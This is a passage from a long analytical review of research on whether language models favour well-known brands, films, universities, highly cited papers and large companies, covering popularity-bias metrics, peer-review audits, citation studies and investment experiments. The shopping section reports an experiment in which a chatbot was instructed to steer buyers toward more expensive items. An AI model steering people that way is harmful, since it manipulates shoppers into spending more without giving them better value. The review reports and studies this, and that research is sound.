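Search can also keep a well-known brand from being recommended. Chu and Hou tested a simple system that showed the model only the five products, out of ten, whose descriptions best matched the buyer's request. The real brand's description matched poorly, so the model never saw it and never picked it. When the system passed on all ten products, the model picked the real brand every time. This result depends on the wording of ten short descriptions, so it can't be used to predict the effect of commercial search engines, but it shows that search can help or hurt famous brands depending on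 how it selects results.

### Global brands, local brands and the language of the question

In an early study of brands, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) asked four models to complete sentences with a positive, neutral or negative word. The models chose positive words more often for global brands such as Nike than for local ones such as Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand. The associations were mostly weak, and strongest in GPT-4o.

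The prompts also labelled each brand as global or local, so fame is not the only possible cause. When the researchers removed the names and kept only the labels, GPT-4o's association grew from 0.14 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). At least part of the effect was therefore a stereotype about global brands in general.

The preference for global brands often reversed when the buyer named a country. Asked to choose between a global and a local brand at the same price, GPT-4o chose the local one 75% of the time, Mistral-7B 76% and Llama-3-8B 85%. Gemma-7B still preferred global brands. The choice also depended on the product. GPT-4o chose local shoes 99% of the time and global electronics 98% of the time. These models are old, but the study shows that a model's preference for global brands can depend on the prompt.

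The language of a question can change which products a model recommends. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, using internet connections in Germany, Norway, Turkey and Estonia. From Oslo, all six answers in English named the global suppliers FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and one also named the Norwegian supplier Fiken. All six answers in Norwegian named Fiken and two other Norwegian suppliers, and none named a global one. Across the four countries, only one of 24 answers in the national language included a global supplier.

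The user's location also affected the recommendations. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German accounting software. For project-management software, however, it named only global suppliers in every language, even though Germany has its own. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software is different because it has to follow national tax rules.

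That makes some of the English answers look like mistakes. Two of the six English answers from Estonia said that local tax and invoicing rules favoured a locally focused product, then listed only foreign ones. Similarly, some models could state both rivers' lengths but still chose the wrong river. The study is small, with six runs per condition and one question per type of software, and its author runs a company that sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers. But the differences in accounting software were nearly total. One plausible explanation is that different products are famous in different languages. QuickBooks is probably the more familiar name in English text, and Fiken in Norwegian text about accounting.

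In a larger audit, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. Gemini and GPT clearly favoured American brands and places, while the Chinese DeepSeek models were more balanced. A bias toward fame alone would not obviously produce that difference, so nationality or the mix of training text probably plays a part.

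### Do shoppers pay more?

A model's preference for established brands could cost shoppers money even if the products are good. Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items.

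People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, but the products they bought had no better Amazon ratings. The increase in spending was largest with the steering version, at over one euro on average, so that figure does not apply to ordinary chatbots. Zac and Gal attribute the extra spending partly to persuasive wording and partly to the products shown. Amazon's search tends to put best sellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands, which often cost more.

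Best sellers are popular too, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots favour popular products more than Amazon does. They seem to favour well-known brands rather than items that many people buy. Star ratings are also a rough measure of value. If buyers expect more from an expensive shirt, a 14-euro shirt may be better than a 9-euro shirt with the same rating.

### How popular are the films that models recommend?

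Researchers who study film and music recommendations usually have no measure of quality that applies to everyone, so they measure the popularity of what a system recommends. The simplest measure is:

average recommendation popularity = total popularity of the recommended items / number of recommended items

A film's popularity might be measured by the number of people who have rated it. Suppose a user has watched two films with 100 ratings each and one with 10,000, and a system recommends three films with 1,000 ratings each. The films watched average 3,400 ratings, and the recommendations average 1,000. By this measure the recommendations are less popular than the films the user watched, because the one blockbuster raises the average, even though the other two films watched were far more obscure than anything recommended.

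*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* deals with this by averaging the logarithms of the popularity figures:

popularity bias = average log popularity of recommended items − average log popularity of items the user has chosen

In the example, the averages in natural logarithms are 6.91 for the recommendations and 6.14 for the films watched. The difference of 0.77 means the typical recommendation is about 2.2 times as popular as the typical film watched. A difference of zero means the two are equally popular, and a negative difference means the recommendations are more obscure.

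The study used MovieLens, a collection of 10 million ratings of 10,000 films. Four language models each received a user's viewing history and recommended ten more films. For comparison, the researchers ran two conventional systems, one that recommends what people with similar histories watched and one that looks for films with similar audiences. They measured accuracy by how often the ten recommendations included a film they had held back from the user's history.

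| Recommender | Popularity bias | Typical popularity relative to films watched | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 1.5 times | 5.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 1.5 times | 8.1% |
| Claude 1 | 0.57 | 1.8 times | 5.7% |
| Conventional, similar users | 0.63 | 1.9 times | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 times | 6.7% |
| Conventional, similar films | 0.96 | 2.6 times | 28.2% |
| Always the most popular films | 1.46 | 4.3 times | 1.4% |
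| Random films | −4.02 | 0.02 times | 0.1% |

Three of the four language models had a lower popularity bias than either conventional system, so language models do not necessarily make popularity bias worse. Chu and Hou reverse this finding in their summary of earlier research. Conventional systems learn from viewing records that also contain far more data about popular films, and each new round of recommendations can skew those records further.

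But the language models were also much less accurate, and inaccuracy can make a system look less biased. If the best conventional system replaced one in ten of its recommendations with a random film, its popularity bias would fall from 0.63 to about 0.17, lower than any of the language models, though its recommendations would be worse. The conventional systems also learned from many users' viewing histories, while the language models were given only one user's history. So the study does not show that a language model would have less popularity bias than a conventional system of the same accuracy. All four models are also several generations old.

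### What prompting changes

The same researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model to match the average popularity of the films the user had watched. This reduced the bias from 0.68 to 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.38 to 0.18 for Claude 2.1, but changed it only slightly for GPT-4 and Claude 1. Accuracy fell by one to two percentage points for every model except Claude 1.

The other prompt asked for niche or less well-known films and no mainstream blockbusters. All four models then overcorrected. GPT-4's typical recommendation was about 0.4 times as popular as the films the user had watched, and its accuracy fell from 8.1% to 0.5%. Some of that loss is due to the test, because the models did not have the list of 10,000 films and a good suggestion that wasn't on it could not count as correct. With this prompt, more than three of GPT-3.5's ten suggestions were unusable, compared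 with fewer than one before.

Telling the model more about the buyer may be a less drastic way to reduce the bias. Monaco and colleagues began some of their shopping questions with a short description of the buyer's stage of life, experience and attitude to price. Ten times as many Google searches was associated with 0.98 extra mentions per hundred answers without a description, and with 0.80 to 0.89 when one was included, depending on the description. The largest reduction was for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. The researchers suggest that a specific request makes the model look for a match instead of listing the best-known brands. But most of the bias remained, and one of the three reductions was not statistically significant.

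### What if users prefer popular things?

Most people's viewing histories are full of popular films, so random recommendations scored −4.02 in the table, which means a typical one was only about a fiftieth as popular as the films users had watched. Recommending every film equally often would suit almost nobody, so the researchers used each user's own history as the target.

Matching a person's viewing history may preserve whatever popularity bias shaped it. People can watch only what they have heard of, so a history full of blockbusters may reflect advertising and earlier recommendations as much as taste. Someone who has already seen the famous films may also want something different next.

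The accuracy measure has a similar weakness. The correct answers are films the user later watched and rated, which are mostly popular. A system gets no credit for recommending an obscure film that the user would have loved but never came across.

An average over users can also hide opposite errors. Suppose one user watches films with about 8,000 ratings and another watches films with about 150. A system that recommends films with about 1,100 ratings to both will have an average bias close to zero, even though its suggestions are about seven times too obscure for the first user and seven times too popular for the second. Reporting the bias separately for users with mainstream and niche tastes would reveal this.

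## Do models favour famous researchers, papers and universities?

Peer review is well suited to testing for a bias toward fame, because researchers can show a model the same manuscript under different authors' names. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

### The same manuscript from different universities

The researchers took ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading journal that covers all the sciences, and removed the authors' names. They attributed each article to 40 invented authors, whose names signalled gender and race, at four real universities. Two of these were prestigious, Harvard and Stanford, and each was paired with a less prestigious university in the same state. The model acted as editor and as reviewer, scoring the article from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject it. The researchers repeated each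 combination 50 times, and the audit produced 402,500 responses.

Prestige had a consistent but small effect. A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant increase. The rise was 1.6 percentage points larger for women than for men. Since half the names were female, this implies that the average rise came entirely from papers attributed to women. The effects might be larger for weaker manuscripts, because the ten tested had already been published and the model rarely rejected them.

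The paper puts more emphasis on its finding that revealing the author's identity cut rejections by 1.7 percentage points, a quarter of the average rate. That isn't an effect of fame, because the same estimates show that the model also rejected papers from the less prestigious universities less often than anonymous ones, by more than a point. The audit included only 500 anonymous reviews of each kind, so 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine reviews, and some of the difference could be chance.

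In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) used 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Nine models scored each paper from 1 to 10 with an invented author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The table shows how often the university changed an accepted paper's score, for five of the models.

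| Model | Highly ranked university scores higher | Lower-ranked university scores higher | Same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8% | 9.4% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most scores didn't change. Some changes were large enough to affect a decision. QwQ-32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when the author was at a highly ranked university, and 17.5% when the author was at a lower-ranked one.

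Macharla Vasu and colleagues also report a stronger hidden bias. They averaged all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of taking the most probable score. If a model gives 70% probability to a score of 6 and 30% to a score of 7, the average is 6.3. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28%. But a difference of only 0.01 points counts as a win, so these percentages show the direction of the bias, not its size.

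The author's publication record had a clearer effect than the university. When the researchers listed 100 publications in leading venues instead of none, the score rose in 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely fell. This comparison is the closest either audit came to testing personal fame, but the authors were invented, so no model could have learned about them in training.

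Higher status doesn't always help. In AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan's *Need or Reputation?* (2026), five models played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of the people asking for it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always chose a PhD candidate over a tenured professor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did so for articles and datasets, but chose the professor for 73% of the CV requests. When the requesters came from different countries, these three models usually favoured the poorer one. Gemini chose the United States in only 5% of its comparisons, and Claude in 8%. Two much smaller models, Gemma 3n E2B and Llama 3.1 8B, usually favoured developed countries.

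The justifications for choosing PhD candidates and poorer countries were mostly about need. Deciding whom to help is a different task from judging someone's work, so a model could favour junior researchers when sharing articles and still give their manuscripts lower scores.

### When is a university's name evidence?

Human reviewers respond to prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked universities. AlDahoul and colleagues note that such effects are larger and more consistent in some fields than in others. Whether models are more biased than people is unclear, because Howell and colleagues did not have people review the same manuscripts as the models.

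The economics trial also tested something slightly different from the audits of models. It varied whether reviewers could see the authors' identities, but the authors' affiliations were real. A real affiliation can indicate, for example, whether a laboratory has the equipment and experience to do a difficult experiment properly. In the audits, the researchers assigned universities at random, so the name of the university contained no information about the paper.

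Howell and colleagues conclude that any effect of the name in their audit is bias. They consider the objection that an editor might reasonably expect better work from a prestigious laboratory, but reply that this makes sense only when papers compete for limited space, and the model judged each paper alone. Yet even without competition, prestige can improve a prediction whenever a paper's quality is uncertain, as with the judge in the earlier example. The model couldn't have known that the labels were random. The audits therefore show an equal-merit gap, which is unfair to the author at the lesser-known university, but they can't show whether the scores would be badly calibrated on real submissions.

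Some signs suggest that the models' use of prestige is not well founded. The drop in editors' scores was largest in the social sciences (1.7%), compared with 1.1% in the biological and 0.5% in the physical sciences. If a university's name mainly indicated laboratory resources, it should have mattered most in the biological sciences. Howell and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive universities. This error is about careers, and a different model might not make it, but it suggests that models can overestimate what a prestigious name implies.

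A better test would use real submissions with their real affiliations. A model would score each paper without seeing the affiliation, and researchers would then check whether the score and affiliation together predicted something like successful replication better than the score alone. If they didn't, there would be no reason to think that showing the model affiliations would make its scores more accurate.

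Removing the names from a paper may not hide who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, probably because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training text. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers. Famous papers are presumably the hardest to anonymise.

### How strongly do models favour highly cited papers?

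Models favour fame much more strongly when they suggest references. For *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the abstracts and introductions of 166 machine-learning papers, without their reference lists, and asked it to suggest a reference for each citation in the text. GPT-4 had no search engine, and the papers had appeared online after its training data ended.

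About 64% of the suggestions matched a real paper in Semantic Scholar, a research database. These papers had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the references the human authors had chosen. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

The follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), covered 10,000 papers from all fields. GPT-4o was given only each paper's basic details and abstract, and suggested as many references as the paper actually had. About 43% of the suggestions matched a real paper. Of those, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers from their field and year, and over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share for the human references. The rankings compare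 papers of the same age, so a preference for older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, doesn't fully explain the result.

Newer models also favour highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed single sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models' references had between 1.3 and 4.5 times as many citations as the ones people had used for the same purpose. The ratio was 3.6 for GPT-5.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The preference was strongest in sentences that cited a paper in support of a claim. It was much weaker in sentences that disagreed with earlier work, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B cited less popular papers than people did.

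Researchers who adopt such suggestions could strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency for scientists and papers that already have recognition to receive more of it. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. Even a small or accidental lead can grow, because a paper with a few early citations is easier to find and so gets cited more than an equally good one. A model that learns from reference lists and then helps write new ones could become part of this cycle. However, the experiments measure only what models suggest, not what researchers go on to cite.

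### Preference, recall or invention?

There are at least three possible explanations for the tilt, and only one of them requires the model to overrate famous papers:

- **Preference:** the model treats highly cited papers as better or more suitable.
- **Recall:** the model can produce only papers that it saw often in training.
- **Invention:** the model tries to cite obscure papers too, but gets them so wrong that they match nothing and drop out of the comparison.

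Invented references could make a model appear to favour famous papers even if it doesn't. Suppose a model generates ten references to famous papers and ten to obscure ones, and gets nine of the famous titles right but only three of the obscure ones. Researchers would be able to find 12 of the papers, and 75% of those would be famous, even though only half of the model's references were to famous papers.

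*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examined how the accuracy of GPT-4.1's references varies with citation counts. The model suggested five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without a search engine. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among 81 references to real papers, those to more cited papers tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of the citation count and the reference's similarity to the true details. The model usually got titles and first authors right before co-authors and journals.

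This supports the idea that models remember famous papers better. Niimi also proposes two thresholds: about 90 citations, where recall starts to be mostly accurate, and about 1,250, above which references are almost perfect. An earlier version, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), puts them at roughly 100 and 1,000. The upper threshold is only a rough guide, because it is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references, and the model still got the year, journal and an author wrong for a paper with more than 12,000 citations.

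Niimi's comparison of the more cited and less cited halves of the sample is weaker evidence. It exaggerates the difference because invented papers have no citations and so automatically fall into the less cited half. Without them, the published averages still imply a difference, with about 24% of references entirely correct in the more cited half and 9% in the less cited half.

Models seem to invent references more often when the right paper is obscure. In Algaba and colleagues' first study, the human references that GPT-4 replaced with invented ones had the fewest citations. But this explains little of the bias toward highly cited papers. When the researchers counted only the cases where GPT-4 had suggested a real paper, the gap in median citations was 1,257, almost as large as before.

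The follow-up by Algaba and colleagues used a stricter check. If GPT-4o produced 12 real references for a paper with 30, they compared those 12 with the paper's own 12 most cited references. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited, so it was adding famous papers that the original paper had not cited, not just reproducing the most famous entries in its list.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that invented references don't cause the tilt. If they did, the tilt should be strongest in the models that invent the most references. Of the six models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the strongest tilt, but it also had the largest share of references that matched a real paper, at 82%.

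Recall is harder to separate from preference. The tilt towards famous papers is weak in sentences that disagree with earlier work. This suggests that some models can recall less popular papers when the context calls for them, so poor recall can't be the whole explanation. But a model may have seen famous papers praised more often, and be repeating that pattern without any view about which papers are better.

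Models don't need to recall papers when they are given a list of real ones. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models random selections of 30 papers from a set of 120 on one machine-learning technique. The models wrote short articles citing at most ten of the 30. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors were invented, the publication years were random, and citation counts were left out.

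The models still concentrated on the same papers. The 12 most cited of the 120 papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely agreed on which papers to prefer. Eight human experts made 53 of the same selections, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. However, one person made 41 of those 53.

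So models share strong preferences even when they don't have to remember anything, but these may not be preferences for fame. All 120 papers had between 50 and 500 citations, which excludes both classics and obscure papers. The models may have liked something about the abstracts, or recognised some of the papers from their titles. None of these studies showed models the same abstract with a high or low citation count chosen at random, which would test for a preference for highly cited papers. The nearest equivalent is the reviewing experiment with 100 publications or none, in which the better record raised scores.

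### Asking models to name experts

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 important scholars and 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI. They compared the answers with lists they had compiled from citation counts and their own judgment. The scholars the models named did not differ significantly from those on the lists in gender, race or country.

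That result can't show whether models overrate famous people, because the scholars on the comparison lists were famous too. The papers the models suggested had fewer citations on average than the listed papers, but almost any selection would, because the listed papers were chosen for having many citations. Tian and colleagues also counted any suggestion with under 100 citations as false, which removed the obscure papers that would have been most informative.

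A fairer audit would take researchers whose work independent experts rate equally highly and check whether models name the better-known ones more often. Models answering from memory probably would, since many of the models Li and Shi tested didn't recognise ordinary working researchers.

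## Do models treat well-known companies as better investments?

Fame should help less in choosing investments than in choosing papers or products. A share's price already reflects much of what investors know about a firm, so a famous and excellent company is a good investment only if it does better than its price implies. A model could be right that Apple is a better business than a small rival and still be wrong to recommend Apple's shares.

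### Equal arguments for buying and selling

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested whether models favour larger companies when the arguments for buying and selling are equally strong. They chose 427 firms that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for five years. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented arguments for buying and selling each one, all with a predicted price change of exactly 5%. For Diamondback Energy, one argument for buying was a deal that would lower its water costs, and one for selling was a set of disappointing wells. Six other models read equal numbers of buy and sell arguments about each firm and had to answer "buy" or "sell". Each model did this ten times per firm, with the arguments in random order.

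The researchers summarised the answers with a score:

score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

The score ranges from −1 for a model that always sells to 1 for a model that always buys, so a score of 0.66 means 83 buys in every 100 decisions.

An earlier version of the paper dropped the minus sign from negative scores, so nine buys and one sell scored 0.8, the same as one buy and nine sells. The score therefore measured how consistently a model chose, not whether it leaned toward buying. On that measure, company size appeared to make little difference to GPT-4.1, which scored 0.43 for the largest quarter of firms and 0.40 for the smallest. The signed scores show that GPT-4.1 leaned slightly toward buying the largest firms and toward selling the smallest, and that its gap between the two groups was the widest of the six models. For DeepSeek-V3, which nearly always leaned toward buying, the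 two versions give almost the same numbers.

| Model | Largest quarter of firms | Smallest quarter | Drop in share of buy decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | −0.16 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 11.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 10.5 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.28 | 0.10 | 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.29 | 7.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.89 | 0.84 | 2.5 points |

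All six models favoured larger firms by a statistically significant margin, but the choice of model mattered much more than firm size. DeepSeek-V3 bought the smallest firms far more readily than GPT-4.1 bought the largest.

Lee and colleagues attribute the size effect to popularity, since larger firms probably appear more often in training text, but they didn't measure how often the firms appeared. Other explanations are possible. Many of the largest American companies are technology firms, a sector the models tended to favor. The arguments also differed from firm to firm, and Gemini may have written more convincing reasons to buy the companies that its training text covered best. Repeating the test with the same arguments but no company names would show how much of the gap comes from the names.

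The sample also leaves out obscure companies. Even the smallest firms in the S&P 500 are large and well known, so the study compares very famous companies with fairly famous ones. The gap could be wider or follow a different pattern for firms that rarely appear in the models' training data.

Choosing to buy when the arguments are balanced isn't clearly a mistake, and neither is picking a known skincare brand over an identical unknown one. But Lee and colleagues also gave the models more arguments against their usual choice than for it. In one published example, the prompt gave one reason for Halliburton's shares to rise 5% and two reasons for them to fall 5%. The model still chose to buy, which was an error given those numbers.

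The models almost always changed their decision when all the arguments went against their preference, but did so much less often when even one argument supported that preference. The researchers tested only the group of firms that each model preferred most, so the results don't show whether models are less likely to change their decisions about large firms than about small ones. The researchers also warn that the method may not work on reasoning models, which can notice that the arguments are unbalanced.

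### Apple, Microsoft and the Gini index

Models repeatedly recommend a few famous shares when given no arguments to weigh. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,200 requests for advice on shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixtures of these. The requests varied in the investor's budget, time horizon, risk tolerance and preferred type of investment, and in the state of the market. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, answered each request five times. The researchers told the models to name the investments, with amounts where relevant, and to give no explanation.

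Qwen-Plus put 32% of the money it allocated to shares into Apple. Microsoft made up 23% of GPT-4o's share recommendations. GPT-4o named about 3.5 companies per answer, so Microsoft must have appeared in roughly 83% of its answers. Microsoft was among the top three shares by amount invested for all seven models. Apple was among the top two for all except Llama 3.1 405B, which showed no preference for it.

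Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists often use for inequality of income. They sorted the recommended products from the least to the most often recommended and calculated:

Gini index = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of products and xᵢ is how often the models recommended the i-th product. For amounts of money, xᵢ is the total invested in that product. The index is 0 if xᵢ is the same for every product and approaches 1 if one of many products gets everything. For money invested in shares, the index averaged 0.95.

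A high index doesn't establish that a model favors well-known companies. If a model recommends ten shares ten times each, its index is 0. If it also recommends ten obscure shares once each, the index rises to 0.41, even though the model now recommends obscure companies more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended 2,961 different shares and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, yet their indices were similar, at 0.91 and 0.94.

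Equal shares are also a strange target for investment advice. Someone who buys the whole market in proportion to each company's value puts far more into Apple than into a small manufacturer. Apple made up less than a tenth of the American market at the time, so Qwen-Plus's 32% was still several times Apple's share under that strategy. But the study doesn't measure whether the recommendations were good, for example by comparing later returns adjusted for risk.

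Zhi and colleagues suggest that the models favour companies with heavy media coverage over those with sound businesses. They measured neither coverage nor business quality, so training exposure is again only a plausible cause. They tried four changes to the prompt, including an instruction to treat every group fairly. These lowered the index by only 0.02 on average, although the fairness instruction lowered it by 0.17 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

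### More optimism with less information

A model that has read more about a company can rate it less favorably. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found this when they compared an American model, GPT-4.1, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek R1. They gave both models the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and asked them to predict each firm's share price and earnings at the end of 2024. Both models' training data ended in the middle of that year.

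GPT-4.1 was more optimistic than DeepSeek, although it was probably trained on less text about these firms. It described the firms more positively and forecast higher earnings, and its price predictions were 2.4 yuan higher on average. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 predicted about 22.0 yuan and DeepSeek about 19.6, while the actual average was 19.3. GPT-4.1's errors on individual prices were also 12% larger. The paper reports much larger errors for GPT-4.1's earnings forecasts, but their size is doubtful because the figures imply an average error of about 4.5 yuan per share when average earnings were only about 0.6.

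Cao and colleagues call this foreign bias, and they trace it to missing news. Over the two years before the models' training data ended, the average firm appeared in 27 articles in their Chinese news database and fewer than two in the American one. Chinese coverage was also more negative. For each firm, they calculated how far the bad news was concentrated in Chinese sources:

negative news gap = (Chinese negative articles − American negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + American negative articles)

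A value of 1 means that only Chinese sources reported bad news about the firm. As this gap grew, GPT-4.1 became more optimistic relative to the other model. The pattern reversed for good news, with GPT-4.1 more pessimistic than the other model about firms whose good news had appeared mainly in China.

The researchers then gave both models summaries of the Chinese news about each firm, and the difference between their forecasts disappeared. DeepSeek's forecasts hardly changed, while GPT-4.1's became less optimistic, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 had been missing the news. This is stronger evidence than the agreement alone, because two models that read the same long text may agree more whatever caused their disagreement. The two models also gave similar forecasts for American firms and for invented firms with Chinese-sounding names, so a general bias toward Chinese names can't explain the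 original difference.

News coverage is only a stand-in for training text, which neither developer has published. The study compares two models' assessments of the same firm, so it doesn't show that either model rates obscure firms above famous ones. It does show that a model can overrate a company because its training text contained too little about it. The effect depends on which facts are missing as well as how many.

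### The distraction effect and look-ahead bias

A company's name can also change how a model rates the sentiment of a piece of news. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) reports such biases in several models, using data from the Japanese stock market. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) examines whether this effect makes forecasts worse.

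Glasserman and Lin distinguish two ways a model's memory can interfere with its reading of a headline. The headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model that has learned that the earnings were poor may classify it as bad. This use of knowledge about what happened next is called look-ahead bias. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 may classify the headline as good, which is an example of the distraction effect, where general knowledge of a company changes how the model reads a headline.

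Look-ahead bias inflates results only when researchers test a model on events from before its training data ended. The distraction effect can also occur with new events, so it matters for real forecasts.

To measure both, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They simulated buying shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for one trading period. Then they repeated the test after replacing the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and also replacing the names of its well-known products. One set of headlines, collected from the web, covered 6,723 companies of all sizes. The other came from the news agency Thomson Reuters and covered 678 companies from the S&P 500.

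The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

| Headlines | Period | With names | Without names | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies of all sizes | Before training data ended | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Companies of all sizes | After | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| S&P 500 companies | Before | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| S&P 500 companies | After | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

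Removing company names from the headlines raised returns in the earlier period, even though the names should have helped GPT-3.5 draw on its training data about what happened next. Glasserman and Lin therefore conclude that the distraction effect outweighed look-ahead bias. But they count all knowledge of a company as distraction unless it concerns the events immediately after the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan as bad news for Allergan, although the shares rose 6% at first. The rating may reflect training data about the deal's collapse months later. That would also be hindsight, which can't affect a forecast about the future.

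The later period is therefore the better test of real forecasting. In that period, removing the names seemed to help for S&P 500 companies and to hurt for companies in general, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that company names made GPT-3.5 overconfident, but their own counts for S&P 500 companies only partly support this. Sometimes GPT-3.5 made a buy or sell call with the name but gave a neutral answer without it. In the earlier period, 51% of these calls were right, little better than chance. In the later period, 63% were right, which suggests that the names provided useful information.

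GPT-3.5 recommended both buying and selling more often for larger companies. Among companies of all sizes in the later period, the average market value was $46 billion for firms it recommended buying, $70 billion for those it recommended selling, and $32 billion for the rest. The model seems to give more definite recommendations about large firms rather than more favorable ones. However, this may be because headlines about large firms contain clearer news. Market values for recommendations made without company names would help to settle that.

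*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models were consistently more confident about larger firms. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) describes research on open Qwen models whose confidence varied with a firm's size, valuation, risk and industry.

### When fame is a result of success

Look-ahead bias can make a preference for famous companies look like skill. Suppose two chip makers had equal prospects in 2015, and one of them later grew enormously and became a household name. A model trained in 2025 has far more text about that company in its training data. If researchers ask the model which of the two was the better buy in 2015, a preference for the more famous name will lead it to the right answer. That preference may not help it choose between two chip makers today.

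Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged this problem, known as look-ahead bias. Testing a model on events after its stated training cutoff helps, but models sometimes contain information about those events anyway. Web search can also reveal later events, because search engines rank old pages partly by what became important afterwards, and publishers may update a page without changing its date.

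Only 1.2% of the papers mentioned survivorship bias, which occurs when a test leaves out companies that failed or disappeared. Such a test can't penalise a model for favouring a well-known firm that went bankrupt. Lee and colleagues' sample has this bias because it includes only firms that stayed in the index for five years. This barely affects their test of preferences, but it would distort any test of whether those preferences made money.

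### What anonymisation loses

Removing company names is a common defence against look-ahead bias, but it can remove legitimate evidence too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, point out that 10,000 layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company.

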